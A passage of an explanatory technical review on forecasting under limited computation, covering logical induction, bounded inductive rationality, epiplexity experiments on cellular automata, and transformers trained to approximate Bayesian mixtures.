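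The evidence for people is stronger. In *Humans are resource-rational predictors in a sequence learning task*, participants predicted sequences from hidden Markov models and received feedback as they went. Most predicted much less accurately than is possible, but almost as accurately as their memory capacity allowed. The researchers estimated capacity from how much the predictions revealed about the hidden state, and measured accuracy from the same predictions. In a separate test, participants with a higher estimated capacity also remembered strings of digits better, which supports the researchers' interpretation. In *Humans efficiently predict in a sequence learning task*, Marzen, Ferdinand and Yu compared people's predictions with those of window models and LSTMs, and found that some participants appeared to predict like LSTMs.

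## Logical induction: forecasting facts that take time to compute

A forecaster can have all the relevant data and still be unsure of a fact because working it out takes too long. The definition of π determines its 87,653rd decimal digit, but someone who has not computed that digit would sensibly give a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7. An ideal Bayesian predictor cannot do this, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*, because the laws of probability make every statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the predictor must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the predictor must give the claim probability zero. This requirement to know every logical consequence at once is called *logical omniscience*.

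The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. By 1977 he was calling time-limited estimates "dynamic probabilities", according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a reasoner need not respect an implication until someone has proved it. In 1983 Daniel Garber linked omniscience to the puzzle of old evidence. Astronomers had long known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that general relativity explains it, yet the explanation still counted strongly in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian would have considered the theory and known its consequences all along, so the discovery could not have changed its confidence in the theory. None of this work settles what probability a reasoner should give the digit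 before anyone computes it.

A standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem the forecaster doesn't can also arrange such bets, so only an omniscient forecaster is completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only safety from bookmakers who also have limited computing time.

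### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

In the logical induction framework, the forecaster sets a price each day for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 0.3. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

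A *trader* is a program that, on each day n, computes for a number of steps polynomial in n and then places orders at that day's prices. As long as some sentences are undecided, its holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every *plausible world*, which is any assignment of true and false that agrees with the sentences proved so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit over time. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

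Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten shares in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The prover then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, but not which one. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market, even if neither sentence ever had a proof of its own.

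A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to give a probability to every possible sequence, but a trader can specialise in one kind of pricing mistake. For example, it might compare the prices of a sentence and its double negation, buy the cheaper one and sell the other, without estimating whether the sentence is true.

### Finding the prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed starts from the case of a single trader whose strategy the forecaster knows. The strategy is a formula that turns today's prices into orders. The following adjustment applies to each sentence:

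new price = old price + number of shares ordered, cut off at 0 and 1.

Sales count as negative orders. If the adjustment leaves all the prices unchanged, the trader cannot profit, because it buys only shares priced at $1, the most they can be worth, and sells only shares priced at zero. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the orders change continuously with the prices.

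A trader might combine two strategies for one sentence. At price p, the first strategy orders 0.8 − p shares and has a weight of 1/4, while the second orders 0.2 − p shares and has a weight of 1/8. If the price is 0.50, then after weighting, the first strategy buys 0.075 shares and the second sells 0.0375. The net order is a purchase of 0.0375 shares, so the adjustment raises the price to 0.5375. At a price of 0.60, the first strategy buys 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.05, so the price doesn't change and any gain by one strategy equals the other's loss.

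The full algorithm does this for a single trader that combines all the polynomial-time traders:

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Each pair is a trader, which places no orders if its program fails to finish in time. Trader k joins on day k.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
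3. Add up all the orders, giving a weight of 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever is true.

The combined trader earns less than $1 over all time, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. The budgets limit the total weighted losses of all the copies to at most $2. A copy with weight w therefore cannot earn more than 3/w dollars. A trader that exploited the market would have a copy that broke this limit, so no trader can exploit the market.

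The limit is far looser than the one for a Bayesian mixture, where a hypothesis with prior weight w can beat the mixture by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The copy of trader 20 with a $10 budget has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, so the proof only limits its winnings from the market to $3.2 billion. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the theory clear, and other weights might give better limits for the traders that matter.

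Continuity also lets the market price sentences about itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 80 cents to selling at 80 or above, no price would balance their orders. Continuous strategies have to switch gradually, so some price does balance them. When there is one such sentence for each day, the price approaches 80 cents, eventually so closely that no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

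### What the criterion guarantees

To prove that a logical inductor has some property, Garrabrant and colleagues usually describe a trader that would exploit any market lacking that property. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining 20 cents each time. Every price must therefore converge. In the limit, the prices satisfy all the laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of $1.

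A forecaster could get every theorem right in the limit by waiting for the proofs, but a logical inductor can learn to predict theorems before they are proved. Suppose that a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, that no general proof of this exists, and that the nth run takes an astronomically long time. The claim that the nth run will print 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down, and its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, long before the run finishes. If the price kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect at least 10 cents in profit. By a similar argument, the prices of quickly generated claims that can be disproved approach zero, so a market can't succeed by pricing everything at $1. The day-n prices of the three separate claims that the nth run prints 0, that it prints 1 and that it prints 2 come to add up to $1, even if nobody can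 tell which claim is true.

The claim "this digit of π is a 7" gets a price of 10 cents only if the digits are extremely distant, because a program can compute the first n digits in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4, 4) has more digits than anyone could write down. They assume that no trader can pick out in advance a subsequence of these digits in which the frequency of sevens differs from one in ten. This assumption is plausible, but nobody has proved it. If it holds, the digits are *pseudorandom* for the traders and the price approaches 10 cents, because a trader who kept buying at 8 cents, for example, would gain 2 cents per share on average.

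Sensible prices can still have a poor record for a long time. Suppose the parity of one distant digit determines whether ten claims in a row are all true or all false, the parity of another does the same for the next hundred, and so on, with each group ten times larger than the last. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each claim before the digit is known. But after a group of a billion true claims, nearly all the claims so far will have been true, though the forecaster gave each a probability of one half. Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantee that average prices match the frequency of true claims holds only if that frequency converges, or if the forecaster learns earlier answers before pricing later claims.

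Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, also compare the limiting prices with Solomonoff's universal mixture. They add symbols to the language for unknown bits, about which the axioms imply nothing. The limiting price of any string of these bits is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the mixture assigns to it, so the total log loss of the limiting prices exceeds the mixture's by at most a constant. A program can compute the prices for any given day, but this comparison applies only to the limiting prices.

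### No deadline and no practical algorithm

The criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and left the prices on all other days unchanged, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from one day's mistakes.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day when the price is still outside some margin after that margin's deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so the price is outside some small enough margin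 after the deadline, and the second search succeeds. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem of arithmetic, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

The step about limiting prices follows from another trading strategy. If the price of a sentence that cannot be refuted fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, and so on. It would spend a total of $1 on an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

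This proof shows that no single method can calculate deadlines for all theorems. Narrower families of claims may still have useful rates of convergence, and Garrabrant and colleagues list the trade-off between running time and convergence as an open problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that the theory also sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of the computation a particular task needs. Convergence rates are easier to find for the universal mixture, and *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) proves some for bits that a computable pattern determines.

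The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. It finds its prices by trying one list after another. Even if prices came only in whole cents, 100 sentences would allow about 2.7 × 10²⁰⁰ lists, and testing a single list can mean checking the combined trader's profit under 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of true and false. Users also cannot direct the algorithm towards a question that needs an answer soon. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use, and compare them with Solomonoff induction rather than with working methods for Bayesian networks. The comparison is reasonable, but the two theories have different weaknesses. Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable, though its total error has a definite limit, whereas a logical inductor is computable but offers no guarantee of when a particular forecast will be good.

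Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing a simpler version of logical induction. It would cover a limited area of mathematics, use traders that run in constant or linear time, and look for approximately stable prices by making many small adjustments. They say that whether such a program would learn logical patterns well is an empirical question.

### Learning which bets to take

An agent acting on a mathematical fact has to make a decision as well as assign a probability. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The only recommendation that follows from Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit. If that is not feasible and the digit is unpredictable, taking the 0.6 seems obviously right, and the paper's theory is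 meant to explain why.

In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program with a limited running time that recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent tests it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

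Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a sure reward x, which varies from round to round, and a reward equal to a new, distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly x. Because the reward always matches the promise, the agent's estimate of its reward must be at least x from some round on. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average in the tests, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. Hypotheses with slightly higher promises raise this bound towards 0.5. Because the estimates cannot be too high on average, the agent has to earn as much as it estimates, which it can do only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure reward when x is above 0.5.

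Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has run out of money can eventually bid again. In their example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round. But a good hypothesis far down the list may wait a very long time to be tested. If others keep bidding 0.5, hypothesis 1,000 needs about 10^217,000 rounds to save 0.5 from its allowance. Replacing n by √n in the formula reduces the wait to about 60 billion rounds, but raises the limit on the overestimate after a million rounds to 0.0033 per round. A larger allowance therefore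 lets the agent test neglected hypotheses sooner, but makes its estimates less reliable in the meantime.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it must need more, because no agent that runs within a time limit can satisfy the criterion for all hypotheses that run within the same limit. Like logical inductors, these agents are guaranteed to behave well only asymptotically. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs are the best possible for a given machine, but they are generally hard to design. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, no theory could tell us how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

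### Judging a method by its average score

Another approach, proposed in MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017), is to draw questions at random from a chosen family and look for the program with the best average score among those that run within a computing limit fixed in advance. The family needs more than one question, because the best program for a single question just prints the right answer. Judging programs by their worst result does not work, because a program that cannot solve every question then does best by always giving a probability of one half. Kosoy's *optimal polynomial-time estimators* are polynomial-time programs that are also judged by their average performance on random inputs.

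Under this standard, extra computation can improve forecasts of whether a number is prime. About one in 230 of the numbers with up to 100 digits is prime. A program that gives every number a 1/230 probability of being prime has an average log loss of 0.040 bits. If it has time to look at the last digit, it can rule out even numbers and multiples of five and give the rest a probability of 1/92, which reduces the loss to 0.035 bits. If it also tries dividing by every other prime below 100, the remaining candidates have a probability of about 1/28, and the loss falls to 0.027 bits. A complete primality test reduces the loss to zero.

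The score depends on the family of questions and on how often each one occurs, and someone has to choose both. MacFie also considers only questions that a program can settle in principle, because a bet on an undecidable statement might never pay out. It is therefore difficult to use his approach to give a probability to a single conjecture. The logician Kurt Gödel discussed the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not zero. He thought its probability approaches one as we check larger n. The philosopher George Boolos asked how far we would have to check for the probability to exceed 0.999. MacFie's approach gives no definite answer, because the conjecture belongs to many families of questions, and a program for any of them could have the correct answer to the conjecture built in.

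## Cellular automata: how one world looks to observers with different computing power

The distant digits of π are fixed, but a forecaster without the time to compute them must treat them as random. Computing time also determines which patterns in an environment a forecaster can use, and how long its model must be to use them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced two measures that make this precise and applied them to cellular automata, deterministic worlds in which a row of cells changes step by step under a simple rule.

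### The shortest description within a time limit

Suppose an observer wants to describe some data in as few bits as possible, using any probabilistic model that runs within a time limit T. The description consists of a program for the model, followed by the data in a code built on the model's probabilities. With an ideal code, the second part is as long as the model's total log loss. Among all programs P that run within T, Finzi and colleagues pick the one that minimises

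length of P + expected log loss of P on the data.

For this program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with this much time can extract. The second is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data, which measures how much still looks random to that observer.

Suppose 90 per cent of a million independent bits are ones. A program that uses this frequency might be 100 bits long and have a loss of 0.469 bits per symbol, so the program and the loss together total about 469,100 bits. Treating the symbols as fair coin tosses would take a million. The epiplexity is about 100 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 469,000. Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

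A longer time limit allows more programs, so the sum of the two terms cannot increase. Either term can still increase on its own, so an observer with more time may need a longer or shorter model.

### Pseudorandom generators

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer sequence of n bits. No polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from n fair coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. The output has k bits of entropy to an observer with unlimited time, because the seed determines it. But it has nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity to any polynomial-time observer.

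With a seed of 128 bits and a million bits of output, an ideal Bayesian predictor averages over 2¹²⁸ possible sequences, each with a prior weight of 2⁻¹²⁸. The log(1/w) bound limits its total loss to 128 bits. Once it has lost that much, it has identified the seed and makes no more mistakes. But checking every seed at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. A forecaster who has no other way to find the seed loses about one bit per symbol, or about a million bits in all.

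Finzi and colleagues prove the general result as follows:

1. Take any fast model, and consider the sequences to which it gives a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). On these it saves at least t bits compared with treating the data as coin tosses.
2. Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such sequences. A truly random sequence is one of them with probability at most 2^(−t).
3. Running the model shows quickly whether a sequence is one of them. The generator's output must therefore be one almost as rarely, or the model would provide a fast test that tells it from coin tosses.
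4. The chance of saving t bits halves with every extra bit, so the expected saving is at most about two bits.

Strictly speaking, the theorem describes what happens as the seed gets longer and does not cover any single seed length, such as 128 bits.

By contrast, the generator's output has low Kolmogorov complexity, even in versions of the measure that limit running time, because the generator and its seed together make a short, fast program for it. But an observer who doesn't know the seed can't use that program to predict the output.

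### The assumption of one-way functions

Pseudorandom generators exist only if *one-way functions* do. A program can compute a one-way function f quickly, but given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because factoring the product seems to be much harder.

The assumption is closely tied to modelling. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) cites a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if computing the length of the shortest fast program for a string is at least mildly hard on average. *The program is still there* (2026) explains that if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the shortest fast program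 for any string, one bit at a time. An observer could use this algorithm to tell a generator's output from coin tosses.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) still described it as a long-standing open conjecture in October 2026. P versus NP was also unsettled at the end of November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This result does not imply P ≠ NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said a proof of P ≠ NP might now be close.

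Even that proof would not settle the question, because NP problems could be hard on average without one-way functions existing. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) discusses this possible world, which computer scientists call Pessiland.

A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, may already have failed. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced a disproof by one of their AI models. The theorem that efficient inference in Bayesian networks requires low treewidth depends on this hypothesis, so if the disproofs are correct, the theorem no longer rules out efficient inference in networks with high treewidth. The existence of one-way functions is a much less demanding assumption, because reversing them has to take longer than polynomial time but not exponential time. Breaking one cipher would not refute it either, since a single one-way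 function is enough. The assumption remains reasonable, but the results about pseudorandomness depend on it.

One-way functions would also make the order of observations matter. Let f be a one-way function that pairs each string of n bits with a different string of n bits. A forecaster who sees a random x and then f(x) loses n bits on x and nothing on f(x). If the forecaster sees f(x) first, it loses n bits on f(x) and then has to predict x. An ideal Bayesian would lose nothing more, because f(x) determines x. A fast forecaster must lose more, because if it predicted x well, sampling from its forecasts would be a fast way to invert f. But under the laws of probability, the total loss is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time model that predicts well in the easy direction can satisfy Bayes's theorem.

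### Reading structure from a training curve

Searching every program that runs within a time limit is impossible in practice, so Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks and estimate both quantities from how the networks train. Counting the bits needed to store a network's weights would often exaggerate its information content, so they count the bits needed to describe the training that produced the weights.

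In their simpler method, the network forecasts each training example before learning from it, and encoding the example takes as many bits as the network's log loss on it. Someone who decodes the examples one by one can repeat the training and get the same network, so the code contains both the examples and the network. To isolate the network's share, the researchers subtract the bits the examples would take under the finished network. The remainder is the area between the training curve and its final level.

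Suppose the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per symbol to 0.6 over ten million symbols, and training ends there. The area between the loss curve and its final value is ½ × 0.4 × 10 million, so the estimated epiplexity is 2 million bits. If the data to be described are another 100 million symbols, their time-bounded entropy is about 60 million bits. A loss that never falls gives an epiplexity of zero, and one that drops almost at once gives a small value. The researchers repeat the calculation for networks of many sizes and, for each computing budget, keep the network with the smallest total of epiplexity and entropy. The budget covers both training the network and applying it to the data.

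The subtraction is a heuristic because it does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length exists and runs within the time limit. A more rigorous method trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network. Any typical examples from the teacher will do, so encoding each one takes only about as many bits as the KL error of the student's forecasts, taking the teacher's as true. These errors add up to the length of the student's description. This method usually takes two to ten times as long and gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank data in a similar order. Both methods can miss a short program if training does not find it.

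### Three rules on the same 64 cells

In an elementary cellular automaton, every cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule gives the next state for each one, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with one to nine layers to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Before each example, they ran the automaton for 1,000 steps from a random start to get past its early behaviour.

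| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Falls quickly and levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's state, or the opposite if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Makes no progress | Close to the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | Falls slowly, and further with more computation | Medium | High |

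For an observer with unlimited time, the three rules are equally easy to predict. To compute the last row from the first, a program needs only the eight bits of the rule and the number of steps. Rule 15 is easy for a weak observer too. Each step moves the whole pattern one cell to the right and inverts every cell. After 48 steps the inversions cancel, so every cell is a copy of the one that started 48 places to its left.

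An ordinary program can find the final row of rule 30 by looking up the rule 48 × 64 = 3,072 times. Finzi and colleagues describe the outcome as intractable to predict with limited computation, which is too strong as a claim about programs in general. The limited observers here are transformers with at most nine layers that must output the final row without writing out the rows in between. The final row looks random to them, and the estimated entropy and epiplexity reflect what such networks learned.

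Another experiment tested how the order of the rows affects prediction. Transformers learned to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible, but fell short of the optimum when they had to infer the first row from the last. The researchers treat rule 30 as a conjectured one-way function. Over eight steps, however, each final cell depends on just 17 initial cells, so the problem has low treewidth, and an exact algorithm can reverse the steps in time proportional to the length of the row, though with a large constant. The networks' shortfall is therefore not evidence that reversing eight steps takes more than polynomial time.

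### Hiding part of the world

A forecaster often has to infer facts that the process generating the data had available from the start. For example, the author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, while the reader has to infer the culprit from them.

Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this problem with four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells. They hid the first h cells of the initial row, with h between zero and five, and trained networks to predict the final row from the remaining cells. Producing the data only requires running the rule and deleting h bits, but to predict well, a network has to allow for 2^h possible initial rows.

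With two cells hidden, there are four candidates. If three of them lead to a one in the next final cell, the forecast for a one is 3/4. If a zero appears, the loss is two bits, and the one remaining candidate predicts the rest without error. The forecasts come from a Bayesian mixture that gives each candidate a prior weight of 2^(−h), where h is the number of hidden cells, so the total loss is at most h bits.

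The networks' losses converged to h bits, but the computation needed to reach this level grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the networks learned to run all the candidates and eliminate those that the final cells contradicted. The estimated epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells, so the networks had to learn more than the rule that produced the data. All the networks had three layers of the same width, so the extra computation went into training rather than into each forecast. The experiment covers only six values of h, the largest with 32 candidates.

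Working backwards does not always require such a search. In a second task, networks predicted sequences of 512 symbols from a random process in which each symbol depends on the one before. They received the correct probabilities for what follows some of the eight possible symbols, but not the others. The networks learned to use the given probabilities and to estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols had followed which so far. Epiplexity was highest when the task required both skills, even though the program that generated the data never estimated anything.

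### A threshold on rule 54

Finzi and colleagues tested how the best model changes with the budget by comparing two ways of predicting rule 54 over 64 steps. Direct models produced only the final row. Step-by-step models wrote out 16 rows, one for every four steps, ending with the final one. The extra rows counted towards both computing time and the length of the description.

With small budgets, the direct models gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, their forecasts improved and their epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models became better, and both total description length and epiplexity dropped sharply. Versions that wrote out two, four or eight rows had no advantage over direct prediction, probably because each stage still covered too many steps to justify the extra output.

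The likely explanation is that the step-by-step models had enough computation to learn the short rule and apply it repeatedly. The direct models did not, so they had to learn larger-scale regularities, such as patterns that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Such patterns do exist under rule 54. But the researchers infer this difference from description lengths, which do not show what a network has learned.

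### Longer models for weaker observers

Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, helps show why a limited observer would need a longer model. Under its short rule, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. An observer with enough time can simply apply this rule to every cell at every step.

A weaker observer can look for recurring objects, such as the glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, a glider moves 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps, so the observer can predict its position with one multiplication instead of 400 updates of the grid. But the observer has to recognise gliders, blocks, oscillators and other objects, and know their speeds and what each collision produces. Describing all this takes far more bits than writing down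 the rule. Larger grids can contain more kinds of object, so the best model may keep growing with the grid.

Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. They call a system emergent if a weak and a strong observer need equally long models for a single step, up to a constant, but over many steps the weak observer's model is longer than the strong observer's by an amount that grows without limit. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the behaviour.

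Chess has a similar contrast. A short program could play perfectly by examining every continuation, but it would need time exponential in the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays at a superhuman level with a feasible amount of computation, but its network has tens of millions of parameters.

Weaker observers do not always need longer models. Finzi and colleagues expect that networks with more computation will usually extract more structure, so epiplexity rises and time-bounded entropy falls. The sudden drop in epiplexity on rule 54 is their counterexample. Such a drop requires a short exact rule and a budget large enough to run it, a combination they consider uncommon. The laws of physics might provide a short program for natural data, but running it would take more computation than any real observer has. The evidence supports only the conclusion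 that the best model depends on the budget and that its length can rise and later fall as the budget grows. An observer who knows the true rule may still forecast better with a different model.

The theory also leaves open how much structure there is to find. Assuming one-way functions exist, the researchers proved that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Logarithmic growth is very slow, and much less than they estimate for some natural data.

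Another experiment used the Lorenz equations, a simple model of a chaotic system. A language model had to predict the system's state long after the start, and did almost equally well whether or not it knew the initial state. It had learned the butterfly-shaped region that the system visits and roughly how often the system visits each part. This case involves limits on both data and computation. The initial state was known to only 10 bits of precision, and chaos removes about 1.44 bits of that precision in each of the system's characteristic periods. Even an observer with unlimited computation could not have predicted the exact state after 30 periods. But that observer could have worked out the butterfly-shaped region from the equations, while the language model had to learn it from examples.

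### Performance at every budget

Comparing two observers at a single budget can be misleading, since one may be better with little computation and the other with more. Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind therefore compares systems across a range of budgets in *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026). A system's *grasp* of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach at each amount of work, with a fixed limit on the extra information it receives. One system dominates another if it reaches every level with no more work than the other. On rule 54, neither way of predicting dominates, because each is better on one side of the threshold.

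Conversely, Sunehag also asks how much extra information a system needs to succeed within a given amount of work. Suppose it has to find the only 20-bit string that a checking program accepts, and tests candidates in order. If the right string comes last, this takes 1,048,576 tests. Each bit of the answer given as a hint halves that number, so ten bits reduce it to 1,024, and a system limited to 1,000 tests needs 11. The same target therefore seems more complex to a system that can do less work, although a better search method might change the numbers.

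A system can also get information from its own earlier work. Hashlife, an algorithm for the Game of Life, stores blocks of cells and what their centres later become. When a block appears again, Hashlife looks up the result instead of simulating the steps. Another example in *From Grind to Grasp* is a system that reports whether the number of ones in a growing string is odd or even. Starting afresh on n bits takes n + 1 steps, but a system that has kept its last answer and its place in the string needs only two. Over the first 1,000 strings, this reduces the total from 501,500 steps to 2,000.

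A shortcut can save computation without taking up much memory or making the model longer. Under rule 102, a cell's next state is 1 if the cell and its right neighbour differ, and 0 if they agree. Over two steps, the right neighbour's influence cancels out, so the result depends only on the cell itself and the one two places to its right. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 1,024 steps a cell's state depends only on its own initial state and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. Step-by-step simulation needs 524,800 cell updates to find this one state. The shortcut moves along about a thousand cells and compares two of them, and its program stays the same length for any number of steps that is a power of two.

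Someone has to discover the shortcut first, and Sunehag counts that work separately. Checking a proposed shortcut by direct simulation takes as much work as the shortcut would save on that case. A proof makes this check unnecessary, and one exists for rule 102. Rule 54's moving patterns have no simple formula like rule 102's, and an observer who learns them from examples saves work overall only after using them for enough forecasts.

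## Neural networks trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian predictor

A forecaster can also do most of its computing in advance by training a neural network on sequences from the environments it expects to meet. Each later forecast then takes a single pass through the network, however much computation the exact Bayesian calculation would need. This is called *amortised Bayesian prediction* because many forecasts share the computation done in training. It is useful only if the network's forecasts come close to the mixture's.

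### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, describe the training as a loop of three steps:

1. Draw an environment at random, with the prior weights as probabilities.
2. Let it generate a sequence.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its log loss on that sequence.

The training sequences carry no labels showing which environment produced them. Suppose half come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. Then 65 per cent of the sequences start with a head and 44.5 per cent start with two heads, so a second head follows the first in 44.5/65, or 68.5 per cent, of cases. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss after one head is therefore 0.685. Bayes's theorem gives the same number, because one head raises the probability of the biased coin to 0.615,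 and 0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5 = 0.685. A network that matched the training frequencies after every possible opening would make exactly the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture, without having Bayes's theorem programmed into it.

The same holds for any set of environments, because the mixture has the lowest expected log loss whenever the environments' frequencies match the prior. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that this result assumes nothing about the network, so it identifies the best possible forecasts without showing that any particular network makes them. To show that a network does, Genewein and colleagues add two conditions: the network must be able to represent the mixture's forecasts, and training must find the parameters that do so.

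After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through the observations in its input. This limits what a prompt can achieve. If the training coins had every possible bias, a prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails would prepare an ideal predictor for a coin with bias 0.7. But no prompt can prepare it for an environment that had zero probability in training. A prompt usually can't prepare it for a random choice between two coins either, because more observations push the posterior towards a single coin.

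### Tests against exact posteriors

Nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian forecast for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues built tasks where they could calculate it. In one, a random function pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output from a set of 20. The network sees the pairs one by one and must predict each output from its input. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, such functions, far too many to memorise.

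Suppose the network has seen 16 of the 20 input-output pairs. Four outputs remain, and 4! = 24 functions fit the data, each with a posterior probability of 1/24. Six of them map the next input to each remaining output, so the exact forecast gives those four outputs a probability of 1/4 each and the 16 used outputs zero, for a log loss of 2 bits. Over all 20 inputs, the ideal predictor's total loss is log₂ 20! = 61.1 bits, which is log₂(1/w) for a function with prior weight w = 1/20!. A predictor that gave all 20 outputs equal probability every time would lose 86.4 bits.

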